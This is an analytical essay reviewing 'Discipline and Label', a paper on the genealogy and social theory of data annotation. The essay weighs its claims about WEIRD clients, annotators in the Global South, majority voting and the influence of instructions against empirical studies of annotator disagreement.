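# "Discipline and Label": Andrew Smart and co-authors on the history and social theory of data annotation

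## What does the paper argue, and in what sense is it a genealogy?

Data annotation is the work of attaching labels, ratings or preferences to data so that developers can use it to train or test AI systems. A person who does this work is an annotator, and the company or research team that orders the labels and writes the instructions is the client. In the simplest tasks, which take a second or two, an annotator sees a photograph and a question, such as "Is there a tiger in this picture?", and clicks yes or no. Several others answer the same question about the same photograph. If enough of them answer yes, the client stores the photograph with the label "tiger". The client repeats this process for several million photographs.

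Developers then use the stored labels to train and test a model. They adjust the model until its answers match the labels on some of the photographs, then check its answers against the labels on others. If the annotators mistook a leopard for a tiger, a model that answers "leopard" is marked wrong. Developers call labels that they treat as correct in this way ground truth. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, trace the term to remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant measurements taken at ground level, as opposed to readings of an image from far above. The annotators here make no such separate observation of the animal and see only the same photograph as the model.

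Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, ask what follows from this arrangement when the picture shows a person and the label is a race or a gender. The seven authors posted the 18-page preprint in February 2024 for researchers who work on fairness in AI. Andrew Smart, the lead author, is a researcher at Google who trained in anthropology, philosophy and cognitive science, according to MINT Lab's *Andrew Smart*, and this background partly explains why a paper about labelling data spends so long on laboratory psychology. In July 2024 the authors presented the work at EASST-4S, a conference on the social study of science and technology, whose programme lists Smart, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2024), *Discipline and label*, in a panel on "digital ghost work". The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri coined the term "ghost work" for the labour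 behind large labelled datasets, and it has since appeared in textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal or proceedings.

### The argument, step by step

The authors do not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People make ground truth. Every label records somebody's judgement, and other people working under other instructions could have made a different one.
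2. Clients define the categories. Technologists in rich Western countries usually write the instructions. For race and gender they fall back, for legal and policy reasons, on state categories, the official classes in censuses, identity papers and forms.
3. Annotators elsewhere apply them. Most annotators live in the Global South, and they sort people whom they have never met, often from societies far from their own.
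4. Models generalise the result. A developer trains a model on the judgements of a fairly small group, and the model extends whatever patterns it found there to everyone.
5. Companies and public bodies use the output on people who had no say in the categories, the labels or the model.

Smart and colleagues conclude from this that data annotation is a form of automated social categorisation, which means judging what social group or kind a person or thing belongs to. They add that it risks freezing categories that keep changing in real life.

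It is hard to dispute that people make ground truth. Högberg and colleagues describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, trained again, and got 92%. Neither set of labels is right until somebody specifies its purpose, which in this case was choosing a landing site. Even then, mission planners have to decide which distinctions they can do without.

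The split between client and annotator also occurs in practice. In a case from Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, discussed again in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025), a French start-up designs a computer vision model in Paris and a contractor in Madagascar labels the data. This fits the argument, though one case does not show how common the split is.

The paper's subtitle is "A WEIRD Genealogy and Social Theory of Data Annotation". WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, a label that dates from 2010, according to the encyclopedia OECS, and describes the populations from which behavioural scientists mostly draw their subjects. Smart and colleagues argue that the clients and their categories are WEIRD, as are many of the people in the data, but that most of the annotators are not, contrary to what a reader who knows the complaint about psychology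 would expect. They also wonder whether the annotators' distance from the clients, the categories and the people in the data distorts the labels in its own way, which they call an "inverse WEIRD" effect.

### The borrowed theory

The main title is a pun on *Discipline and Punish*, Michel Foucault's history of the prison. The authors take from Foucault the claim that how a society settles what is true always depends on how it organises power. Suppose an annotator marks the person in a photograph as a woman, but the client's answer key has "man". The annotator may be the better judge, but the key still determines which answer enters the dataset, and a model that learns from the dataset will later give that answer with no trace of the disagreement. The authors say the client has epistemic authority, the standing to decide what counts as knowledge, and they point out that this authority passes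 on to the model's outputs.

For state categories, *Discipline and Label* draws on James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which is about governments that simplify a society in order to run it. Scott compares such categories to maps. A map-maker keeps only what the map's purpose requires, which is harmless until the map-maker has the power to make the land resemble the map. A company that maps a forest by its timber yield will, if it can, end up with a forest that grows little besides timber. In annotation, a form with two gender options becomes a labelling task with the same two options, and then perhaps a face-checking system that recognises only two genders. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Lines of Sight*, mention facial verification checks that locked transgender drivers out of Uber, though they do not trace the fault to any particular set of labels.

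Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist and one of the seven authors, makes a different objection to state categories, that they are a poor guide to inequality. Two people with very different skin tones may tick the same box on a form and still be treated quite differently. An annotator who records only the category loses the difference in skin tone. A developer who then compares error rates by category will not notice if a face recogniser fails mainly on the darker-skinned people within a category.

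Pierre Bourdieu used the word *habitus* for the habits of perception that people acquire by growing up in a particular place and class, and that they use without thinking. The authors write that state categories belong to a society's habitus whether or not its members agree with them. An annotator from Brazil, where the census has a category for brown or mixed people (*pardo*), may see a face as *pardo* but still have to choose a label from an American client's list that has no such category.

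Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, also considers how classification affects the people classified. Unlike granite, which stays the same whatever geologists call it, people learn how others classify them and change in response, so the class itself changes. For example, after a platform trains a moderation model on posts labeled "hateful", users may find out which words it flags and respell them, or a group may adopt an old insult as a name for itself, so the labels soon go out of date.

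Some of these borrowed ideas conflict. If habitus is deeply ingrained, annotators will apply their own categories whatever instructions the client writes. But if clients have as much power as the passages from Foucault and Scott suggest, annotators' backgrounds should barely affect the labels. The authors' argument needs both influences, and they cannot determine from theory alone how strong each one is.

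### Genealogy, and the case of ImageNet

In philosophy, a genealogy is a critical history that shows how a practice everybody takes for granted arose from contingent events and relations of power. Nietzsche wrote one of morality and Foucault one of the prison. Smart helped bring the method to datasets as a co-author of *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a "genealogy of machine learning data" built on four questions. How do the makers of a dataset explain their decisions? Under what conditions, including accidental ones, did the dataset come about? How did it become an authority, and how did that affect research? What routines now govern how data is collected and labelled? The team planned to answer these questions by reading documentation, interviewing the creators and others who had worked on the datasets, tracing citations, and doing fieldwork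 in places like Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

They chose ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that did much to start the current era of AI. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), by Hanna, Amironesei, Nicole, Denton and Smart, is a critical history of ImageNet. The same five people had already told the story for general readers in *Lines of Sight*. According to *Lines of Sight*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started the project at Princeton in 2007, against the advice of senior colleagues and without the federal money she had applied for. Li took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words that the cognitive psychologist George Miller had developed in the 1980s. She took millions of pictures from search engines and photo-sharing sites, and somebody had to check them.

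Only two years earlier, Amazon had opened Mechanical Turk, a website where clients pay strangers small sums to do small tasks. Li later called the site a "godsend". About 49,000 annotators in 167 countries did the checking. Högberg and colleagues point out that the project had to assume that people of such varied backgrounds would all read the pictures in the same way. This is the interchangeability assumption, the idea that any competent annotator would give the same label.

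This was attractive because of its scale. In 2010 an established competition for image recognition, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 classes. The ImageNet competition, which began that year, had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, write that a small group of annotators could no longer do the job. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, which established the dataset's reputation. Other teams copied the method. The team behind *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which set out to label more than 2.5 million objects in photographs, used Mechanical Turk for every crowdsourced task. When the survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* appeared in 2016, its writers could assume that any reader had already seen at least one such task. In nine years an improvisation had become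 a practice that nobody needed to explain, which is the kind of practice a genealogist looks for. Amazon permanently shut the platform on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

By comparison, "Discipline and Label" contains rather little history, and it is better read as a social theory with some history attached. The authors say they are offering the beginning of a genealogy, not a unified history, and they mostly synthesise other people's studies. The longest historical stretch concerns psychology. Psychologists moved from pencil and stopwatch to tasks on a computer screen, and they made statistical inference their standard method between about 1940 and 1955, just when AI was taking shape as a discipline. The dates coincide and the methods are similar, but a genealogy would have to show that something passed from one field to the other. The ImageNet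 story does contain such a link, because the psychologist Miller's word list became the dataset's categories.

Even a complete history might not show whether the labels are correct. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. A correct label on a picture of a red fox stays correct regardless of how the client found the annotator or what the annotator earned.

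A genealogist can reply that the aim was never to refute labels. Hanna and colleagues want to show that datasets "could, in fact, be otherwise", so that people notice the choices behind them again. That is fair, but it doesn't address whether the labels are valid. A bolder reply is that the origin of a label sometimes determines what it means. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a much-used dataset of mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous from a field guide. Whoever compiled it put all the mushrooms of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones, and no record survives of which those were. A model with a perfect score on this dataset has learned to separate mushrooms listed as edible from all the others, and only somebody who knows the history can tell. So origins do bear on validity, but showing this requires tracing a particular decision to its effect on particular labels, rather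 than observing in general that power shaped a practice.

### Is all annotation social categorisation?

Labelling somebody's race plainly requires social judgement. Deciding whether a post is offensive does too, since the answer depends on who is speaking, about whom, and what people like that can say to one another. But annotators also draw boxes round cars. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026). They list tasks including drawing boxes, identifying plants, scoring essays, picking the better of two AI answers and writing captions.

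They also separate five sources of trouble, only some of which involve the annotator's outlook. An annotator may fail to follow the instructions (error). The instructions may not settle the case (ambiguity), or the data may not (impossibility). The answer may depend on the annotator's values and beliefs (subjectivity). Or the wrong sort of annotator may have given it (identity), as when an AI model answers a question meant to find out what humans prefer. If two annotators draw different boxes round the same car, the cause is most likely ambiguity, such as whether to include the wing mirror, and one more line in the instructions will resolve it. Checking a proof is even further from social categorisation, because if two annotators disagree about whether a step follows, at least one of them has made a mistake, whatever their backgrounds.

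The boundary is not always where one would expect. Judging skin tone sounds like taking a measurement, yet Harvey and colleagues count it among the tasks that subjectivity affects. A defender of the thesis could also answer that somebody still chose the list of things to draw boxes around. That choice can matter a great deal. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Hanna and colleagues report that its software had variously classified her as "bicycle", "vehicle" and "other", and made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Jaywalking is a rule about how people ought to use a street, so a social norm seems to have influenced how objects were categorised. But the example supports only the view that people construct ground truth, which Högberg and colleagues hold for every dataset, including those that come straight from scientific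 instruments. That view is broader and weaker than the claim that annotators sort people into social groups.

Smart and colleagues partly concede the point later in the paper, where they restrict their analysis to annotators who decide when a social category applies to individuals or groups in the data. The thesis holds up well with that restriction, which can cover some of a dataset's labels and not others. ImageNet, for example, had labels for kinds of people as well as for red foxes and spatulas. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) describe the problem with the labels for people as "automated essentialism", the sorting of human identity into a fixed number of classes by appearance alone. When the journalist Julia Carrie Wong uploaded a photograph to ImageNet Roulette, a demonstration that Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen had made with a model trained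 on ImageNet data, it returned an ethnic slur as the label. ImageNet's creators soon removed such labels, but Hanna and colleagues point out that the categories survive in other machine learning systems.

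## Do labels generalise any better than the results of psychology experiments?

A client may collect labels from a few hundred people and use them to train a model that classifies the posts and faces of millions. Psychologists have long generalised in a similar way, from a few students in a laboratory to the human mind, and Smart and colleagues argue that the objections to doing so also apply to annotation.

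### The analogy with the laboratory

Psychologists arrived at Fitts's law, which predicts how much accuracy people lose when they move a hand faster, using pencil, paper and a stopwatch. Computers later let them time responses far more precisely, but many of the tasks bore little resemblance to ordinary life. In the Stroop task, for instance, which began on printed cards and later moved to the screen, a participant sees the word "red" in blue letters and has to name the colour of the letters, something hardly anyone does outside a laboratory. Psychologists call a task's resemblance to everyday life ecological validity, and they gave up some of it for precision. They then presented the results as findings about people in general, which makes sense only if culture and social position don't affect how anyone performs.

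Like a subject in a psychology experiment, an annotator sits at a screen and repeatedly answers a contrived question about material taken out of context. A model trained on the answers then generalises them to everyone, so annotation relies on the interchangeability assumption just as psychology relies on the assumption of a universal human mind.

The analogy is useful but limited. Fitts's law came from an artificial task and still holds, so artificiality alone does not stop a result from generalising. A moderation model's task may also be rather artificial. If the model receives posts one at a time, without the surrounding thread, its task is close to the annotator's, even if neither is much like reading a friend's joke.

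A bigger difference is that a psychologist who asks people whether a post is offensive treats the answers as facts about those people, while a client who asks the same question treats them as facts about the post. The client also often keeps no record of who gave the answers. This hardly matters for a picture of a red fox, but it leaves developers worse off than psychologists when the question is whether a post is offensive, because without a record nobody can check whom the sample left out.

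### Hume's problem and a smaller one

Smart and colleagues trace the difficulty to David Hume's problem of induction. Anyone who reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the two are alike, and Hume asked what could justify this assumption. Logic can't, because the next case could be different without contradiction. Experience can't either, because induction's past success is a reason to expect more of the same only if one already trusts induction. Smart and colleagues say that psychology and machine learning both beg the question in this way, by assuming the human regularities they set out to demonstrate.

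Their argument doesn't need Hume's problem of induction. That problem affects all inductive reasoning equally, so a client couldn't use it to decide which labels to distrust. It would apply even to labels from a perfectly random sample of everyone alive, and to the law of gravity. It would also undermine the evidence that Western students are unusual, since that is itself a generalisation from samples.

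It is enough to make the weaker point that a sample may differ systematically from the people to whom somebody applies the result. Unlike Hume's problem, this can be checked. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, which coined the acronym, say it is reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that people vary little in what is being studied, or if the sample comes from near the middle of the human range. People probably vary little in how they label red foxes, but they may well vary more in what they label offensive, and a client who hires whoever is cheap and available has no particular reason to think that those people are near the middle.

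### How unusual are WEIRD people?

Psychology's samples were narrow. Henrich and colleagues cite the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's survey of leading journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of the subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples were made up only of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculate that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be a research subject as a random person from outside the West.

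A narrow sample is misleading only if the people in it differ from everyone else, so Henrich and colleagues also gathered studies that compared populations. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. Americans were the most susceptible of the groups tested, and people in some small-scale societies were much less so. Americans also made some of the most equal offers in games about dividing money. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence was patchy. They still expected people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but they complained that nobody could tell which parts were shared.

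In *Psychology's Weird Problems* (2023), Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue that psychology has at least four WEIRD problems, and that wider recruitment addresses only the problem of participants. Researchers also rely on WEIRD theory, such as the assumptions that explanations lie inside the individual and that findings should hold for all humans. They use WEIRD methods, which mostly resemble a school test in which the researcher sets a problem and the participant solves it. WEIRD institutions fund and publish their work.

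This fits annotation rather well. A client who hires in Nairobi instead of Ohio has changed the participants, but the annotators still, in effect, take a school test with an answer key, on categories somebody else chose. If Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs are right, Smart and colleagues should expect a distant workforce to make annotation less WEIRD in only one of four respects.

Psychology and annotation have also shared a workforce. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs report that 35% of the studies in that same social psychology journal between 2014 and 2018 recruited participants only from Mechanical Turk, the website that ImageNet's creators had used. This is a more concrete link between the two fields than the parallel dates in "Discipline and Label". It also complicates the paper's account of annotators, because the people on Mechanical Turk came mainly from the United States and India, and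 were younger, more educated and more liberal than the general population. Whether a dataset could show an inverse WEIRD effect therefore depends on where the client hired its annotators.

The largest test of whether location matters seems at first to go against the WEIRD critique. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) repeated 28 published studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings replicated. Results varied more between findings than between places, and differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures.

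In reply, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that 39% of the Many Labs 2 participants came from American samples, and that every site was either a university or Mechanical Turk. Their simulations suggest that the design had little power to detect cultural differences. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan are among the co-authors, so they are defending their own thesis, but their own reanalysis of the data with better measures of culture barely changed the conclusions. Many Labs 2 is best read as weak evidence of uniformity and no evidence of large differences.

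The term "WEIRD" is part of the problem. The Many Labs team scored each country on the five traits in the acronym, averaged the scores and split the countries into two groups. Gervais (2021), in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, objects that "WEIRD" was only a catchy reminder to think about human diversity, and that treating it as a measurement gives silly results. Chile was grouped with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, and a university in the United Arab Emirates with gold-leaf pillars counted as not rich. The same objection applies to "Discipline and Label", which sorts clients and annotators into WEIRD and non-WEIRD and says little about which differences between countries such as Kenya and the Philippines would matter for a particular label.

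Many Labs 2 measured experimental effects, which are usually differences between two conditions, whereas a client collects the labels themselves. Suppose that 30% of people in one country and 70% in another find a post offensive, and that both figures rise by ten points when readers learn who wrote it. A replication project would report no variation because the effect is the same in both countries, even though the labels would still differ by 40 points.

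### More annotators, same gap

The same invented figures show that a larger sample makes an estimate more precise but not more representative. Suppose 30% of the people in pool A and 70% of those in pool B find the post offensive. A client who asks 100 people from A will typically get an answer within about five points of 30%. With 10,000 people, the typical error falls to about half a point. But if the platform's users come equally from both pools, the right figure for them is 50%, and a larger sample from A will still give about 30%.

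Clients often make the gap wider. Smart and colleagues complain of a common belief that as few as three annotators can establish the one correct label. If three people vote, the post gets the label "offensive" when at least two of them choose it. For a pool in which a proportion *p* would choose it, the probability of this is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For pool A this gives 21.6%, and for pool B 78.4%, so a 40-point difference in opinion becomes a difference of nearly 57 points in labels. With eleven voters the gap widens further, to 7.8% against 92.2%. Majority voting works well when there is a right answer and annotators make occasional slips, because the slips cancel out. Here it shrinks the minority share in each pool, so both datasets show more agreement than the annotators had.

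If the client knows which pools exist and how many users belong to each, it can solve the problem without any philosophy by hiring from both and keeping the individual answers. The hard part is finding out which differences between people divide them into pools.

### Are annotators interchangeable?

Labels for offensive language clearly do not, even within one country. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, and measured their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs and support for free speech. Some posts were hostile to Black people, some contained harmless swearing, and some were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The researchers asked for personal opinions and did not define offensiveness, so the annotators' own views had plenty of opportunity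 to affect their ratings.

Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so this score statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Race mattered much less, with Black annotators giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of the posts in African American English. Annotators with higher scores for racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

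A further study was closer to ordinary annotation, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six ratings per post. Again, people with more racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, and conservatives found the posts in African American English more offensive. Sap and colleagues then compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. This is suggestive at best, because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, both correlations are weak, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

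So the interchangeability assumption fails within a single WEIRD country. This supports Smart and colleagues' argument, but it also makes the WEIRD category look less important. A client that hired only Americans would still get different labels depending on which Americans it hired, and their beliefs would matter more than their self-reported race.

Other research has compared annotators from different countries. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, has annotators in the United States and India, and two of the paper's authors helped to build it. D3CODE has annotators in 21 countries. For CREHate, annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether the same English-language posts were hate speech, and the labels from all five countries matched on only 56% of the posts. Some of the disagreement is chance, since small panels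 from the same town would also split on borderline posts. A Singaporean label that differs from the American one is a distortion only if the client wanted to know what Americans think.

An annotator's background seems to matter less when less is at stake politically. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) had 543 people in Britain and the United States read comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube and mark which of ten social purposes each served, such as giving support, sharing knowledge or picking a fight. Across 28,775 annotations, the platform a comment came from had the strongest effect on the labels, while gender, age and education had modest effects. Men, for example, chose an average of 1.83 labels per comment and women 1.70.

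If people in the same group read comments in the same way, they should agree with each other more than with outsiders. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that they do, but their figures are mixed. Agreement among all annotators on whether a YouTube comment expressed similarity was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.17 among women and 0.12 among men. For several other labels, splitting people by gender or nationality made no difference or lowered agreement.

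This objection is one form of a wider one about the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of that person's group. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues have tested this kind of inference in annotation. In 2023 they found that giving a model the annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve its predictions of their individual toxicity labels. In 2025 they found that training could improve models' predictions, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular annotators. A client who hires one woman from Lagos to supply "the Nigerian female perspective" is therefore likely to get her individual views, which may differ from those of other Nigerian women.

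The objection is right about individuals, but it doesn't show that annotators are interchangeable. Group membership can make a large difference to a dataset even when it is a poor guide to each annotator's answers. In the invented example, two people from the same pool agree 58% of the time, and two people from different pools agree 42% of the time, so guessing one annotator's answer from their pool would often be wrong. Yet when three people from each pool vote on the labels, the two pools' results differ by nearly 57 percentage points.

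### Is the annotator's background the right thing to worry about?

Harvey and colleagues treat annotation as measurement, so they would instead start by asking what concept a label is meant to capture and whether it succeeds. Of their five sources of trouble, only subjectivity and the use of the wrong annotators cover Smart and colleagues' concerns.

The distinction matters in practice because all five problems can show up in the data as low agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected the work and refused to pay for it, although an unclear task was the more likely cause. High agreement can mislead as well. One team they interviewed was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, and found that annotators agreed more when they labelled whole exchanges instead of sentences. But then a lawyer who repeated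 an insinuation five times counted the same as one who made it once, even though the repetition might sway a jury.

They suggest some simple tests. An "impossible to say" button separates cases where the post lacks information from cases where the instructions do. Asking the same annotator again some weeks later helps to separate random slips from settled opinions. If the people in pool A keep giving the same answers, carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap between the pools. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported repeating questions in this way.

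This is a better guide for a client than "Discipline and Label", which offers no way to distinguish a cultural difference from a badly worded question. But Harvey and colleagues' remedy for subjectivity is to improve the instructions and refine the categories, which Smart and colleagues have reason to be uneasy about. A client could define "offensive" so tightly that pools A and B gave identical answers. The label would be reliable but would no longer record what either pool finds offensive.

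## Who decides what a label says, the annotator or the client?

"Discipline and Label" claims both that clients impose their categories and that annotators' backgrounds shape the labels. The stronger one influence is, the less room it leaves for the other. If a client could write instructions so tight that every annotator gave the same answer, differences in the annotators' backgrounds would not affect the labels.

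Smart and colleagues say that a label mixes the annotator's own views, the annotator's skill at recognising what is in the data, and the annotator's guess about what the client wants. That guess affects how much the annotator's views and skill show in the label. Gonzalo, who marked hateful posts for a platform in Venezuela, gave an example in an interview with Miceli and Posada for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). He said that the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and that the client marked answers it disagreed with as wrong. If Gonzalo labels that post "not hateful", a Latin American annotator has recorded the client's opinion.

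This removes the contradiction, but it is so loose that almost any set of labels would fit. Annotators' own views would explain any differences between groups, and everyone guessing what the client wants would explain any agreement. Testing the idea requires measuring how much each of these influences the labels.

### Inside the annotation companies

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia gave piecework to about 60 refugees and migrants from the Middle East. In Buenos Aires, annotators took their questions to a reviewer. The reviewer could pass them up through the team leader and the quality department to the client, who had the final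 say. Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered being certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

A potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles in footage of a petrol station and let them choose the categories. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car. The freedom made them uneasy. Nati, the quality analyst, said that they tried to see the task as the client would and guess what it would value. This is good evidence for the third ingredient, because the team looked for the client's answer even though the client had given them no categories to obey.

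A project in Sofia is harder to interpret. Annotators sorted photographs of people by sex, age and "ethnicity" for a client building a face recogniser. The seven ethnicities included Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but none clearly fit people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came from. Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that the researchers thought the task difficult, and told them that everything was clear. Miceli and colleagues explain such reactions with Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a classification so that it seems natural. This makes the theory hard to refute, because an annotator's agreement with a category counts as evidence that the client has successfully imposed it, and an objection still counts as evidence that the client is imposing it. Ali also spoke limited English, and Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that some interviewees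 in Sofia oversimplified their answers for that reason.

Written instructions are firmer evidence. Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents from a company in Buenos Aires and three platforms operating in Venezuela, and conducted 55 interviews. One task used the categories White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, which made no sense to many of the Latin Americans who had to apply them. In other instructions, "foreign language" meant any language but English, and every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. Most of the software made annotators choose from a menu and didn't let them add options. Some documents warned that the client would ban people who gave inaccurate or low-quality answers. Miceli and Posada found that accuracy meant agreement with the client.

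Annotators still have more influence than they appear to have in the documents. Many instructions came only in English, which most of the people Miceli and Posada interviewed knew poorly. Annotators therefore wrote guides for one another in Spanish, with translations, extra examples and advice on avoiding bans. An annotator who relies on such a guide is following a colleague's interpretation of the client's rule. Shared guides also weaken the usual check on quality, because five annotators who learned the task from the same guide do not make five independent judgements.

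In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and describe the same behaviour, which they call "performative alignment". Annotators who fear they won't get paid suppress their own reading and guess the client's. The review bases this point on a few of those papers and does not count how often it happens. The evidence also comes from a rather small group of people. Elisabeth and Nati appear in both of Miceli's studies, Julian Posada co-wrote the second study and the review, and Ding Wang co-wrote the review and "Discipline and Label". More importantly, none of the fieldwork compared the labels people gave under pressure with those they would have given freely, so it doesn't show how many labels the pressure changes.

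### Changing the instructions

Experiments can help answer this question. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, where the client asks for annotators' own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, where the client asks them to apply a rule. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, but only one received detailed guidelines.

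| What the group received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria, with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A question about the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement was 74%, but the figures imply that chance alone would produce about 67%, because the annotators put most posts in the same class. Full guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. The people who received the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal view.

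Both claims in "Discipline and Label" can be true of different tasks. When a client writes two lines and a definition, annotators fill the gaps with their own views, so it matters who they are, though it matters much less if the client writes a full rulebook. Smart and colleagues discuss this distinction and stress that no design removes subjectivity altogether. Röttger and colleagues agree, but found little of it left in their experiment. That experiment was small and covered one kind of post, and a rulebook for something vaguer, such as empathy, might not work as well.

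Another benefit of detailed guidelines, according to Röttger and colleagues, is that outsiders can read the rules and object to them, but this requires the client to publish them. One client that hired the company in Sofia to label photographs of damaged cars asked Miceli and colleagues not to describe its categories because it considered them a strategic advantage.

Clients can also influence annotators without meaning to. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which annotators wrote questions to test language models, rather than labels. The instructions contained sample questions, and on average 72.7% of the samples for a dataset shared one pattern of words, such as "How long did". The same patterns appeared in 60.5% of the questions annotators then wrote.

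To check whether "how long" is just the normal way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with samples and 38% of those written without. In a second task, 32% of the questions written with samples asked "What is the name", compared with 8% of those written without. Ten people is very few, and writing a question leaves more room for imitation than clicking yes or no, but the differences are large. Smart and colleagues mention this kind of bias as a problem for the assumption that annotators are interchangeable. It seems to support that assumption instead, because samples that lead everyone to the same phrase make annotators more alike.

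### Telling annotators who wrote the post

A client can also change what annotators know about the data. In one experiment, annotators showed less bias when they learned that a text resembled Black American English. Smart and colleagues write that the biases "completely disappeared", and they cite *Annotators with Attitudes*, the 2021 study of annotators' racist beliefs, instead of the earlier paper by some of the same researchers that reported the experiment.

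That paper is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019). They had noticed that in a widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" correlated at 0.42 with signs of African American English. They then collected five annotations per tweet for a sample of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, with different annotators in each. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw an estimate of its dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. All answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

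For tweets in African American English, the average score for offending anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44, both when annotators had information about dialect alone and when they considered the author's race. Among annotators who considered race, about 30% of the answers were still "yes". The score for personal offence fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when annotators considered race, but information about dialect alone made no significant difference. These comparisons involve only tweets in African American English, so they don't show whether the gap between dialects closed. Röttger and colleagues also interpret the experiment as having reduced the bias without definitively eliminating it.

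Smart and colleagues point out that even the reduction has two possible explanations. Annotators may have understood the tweets better, or they may not have wanted to look racist. Of the three ingredients, the first explanation involves better recognition, and the second involves a guess about what the client wants to hear. An experiment could try to separate these explanations by using tweets that are plainly insulting in any dialect. Better understanding should not change those ratings, but a wish not to look racist would probably lower them too.

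### Where annotators live and what they earn

About 75% of the annotators in that experiment described themselves as white, so it is a poor illustration of people in the Global South judging data from rich countries. Smart and colleagues say most annotators are in the Global South, but they also say that reliable estimates are hard to find because companies often don't publish the figures. The premise behind the inverse WEIRD effect is plausible, but it is not based on a public count. Even a count by country could mislead, because the refugees in Sofia would be counted in the European Union, although the argument is about their upbringing.

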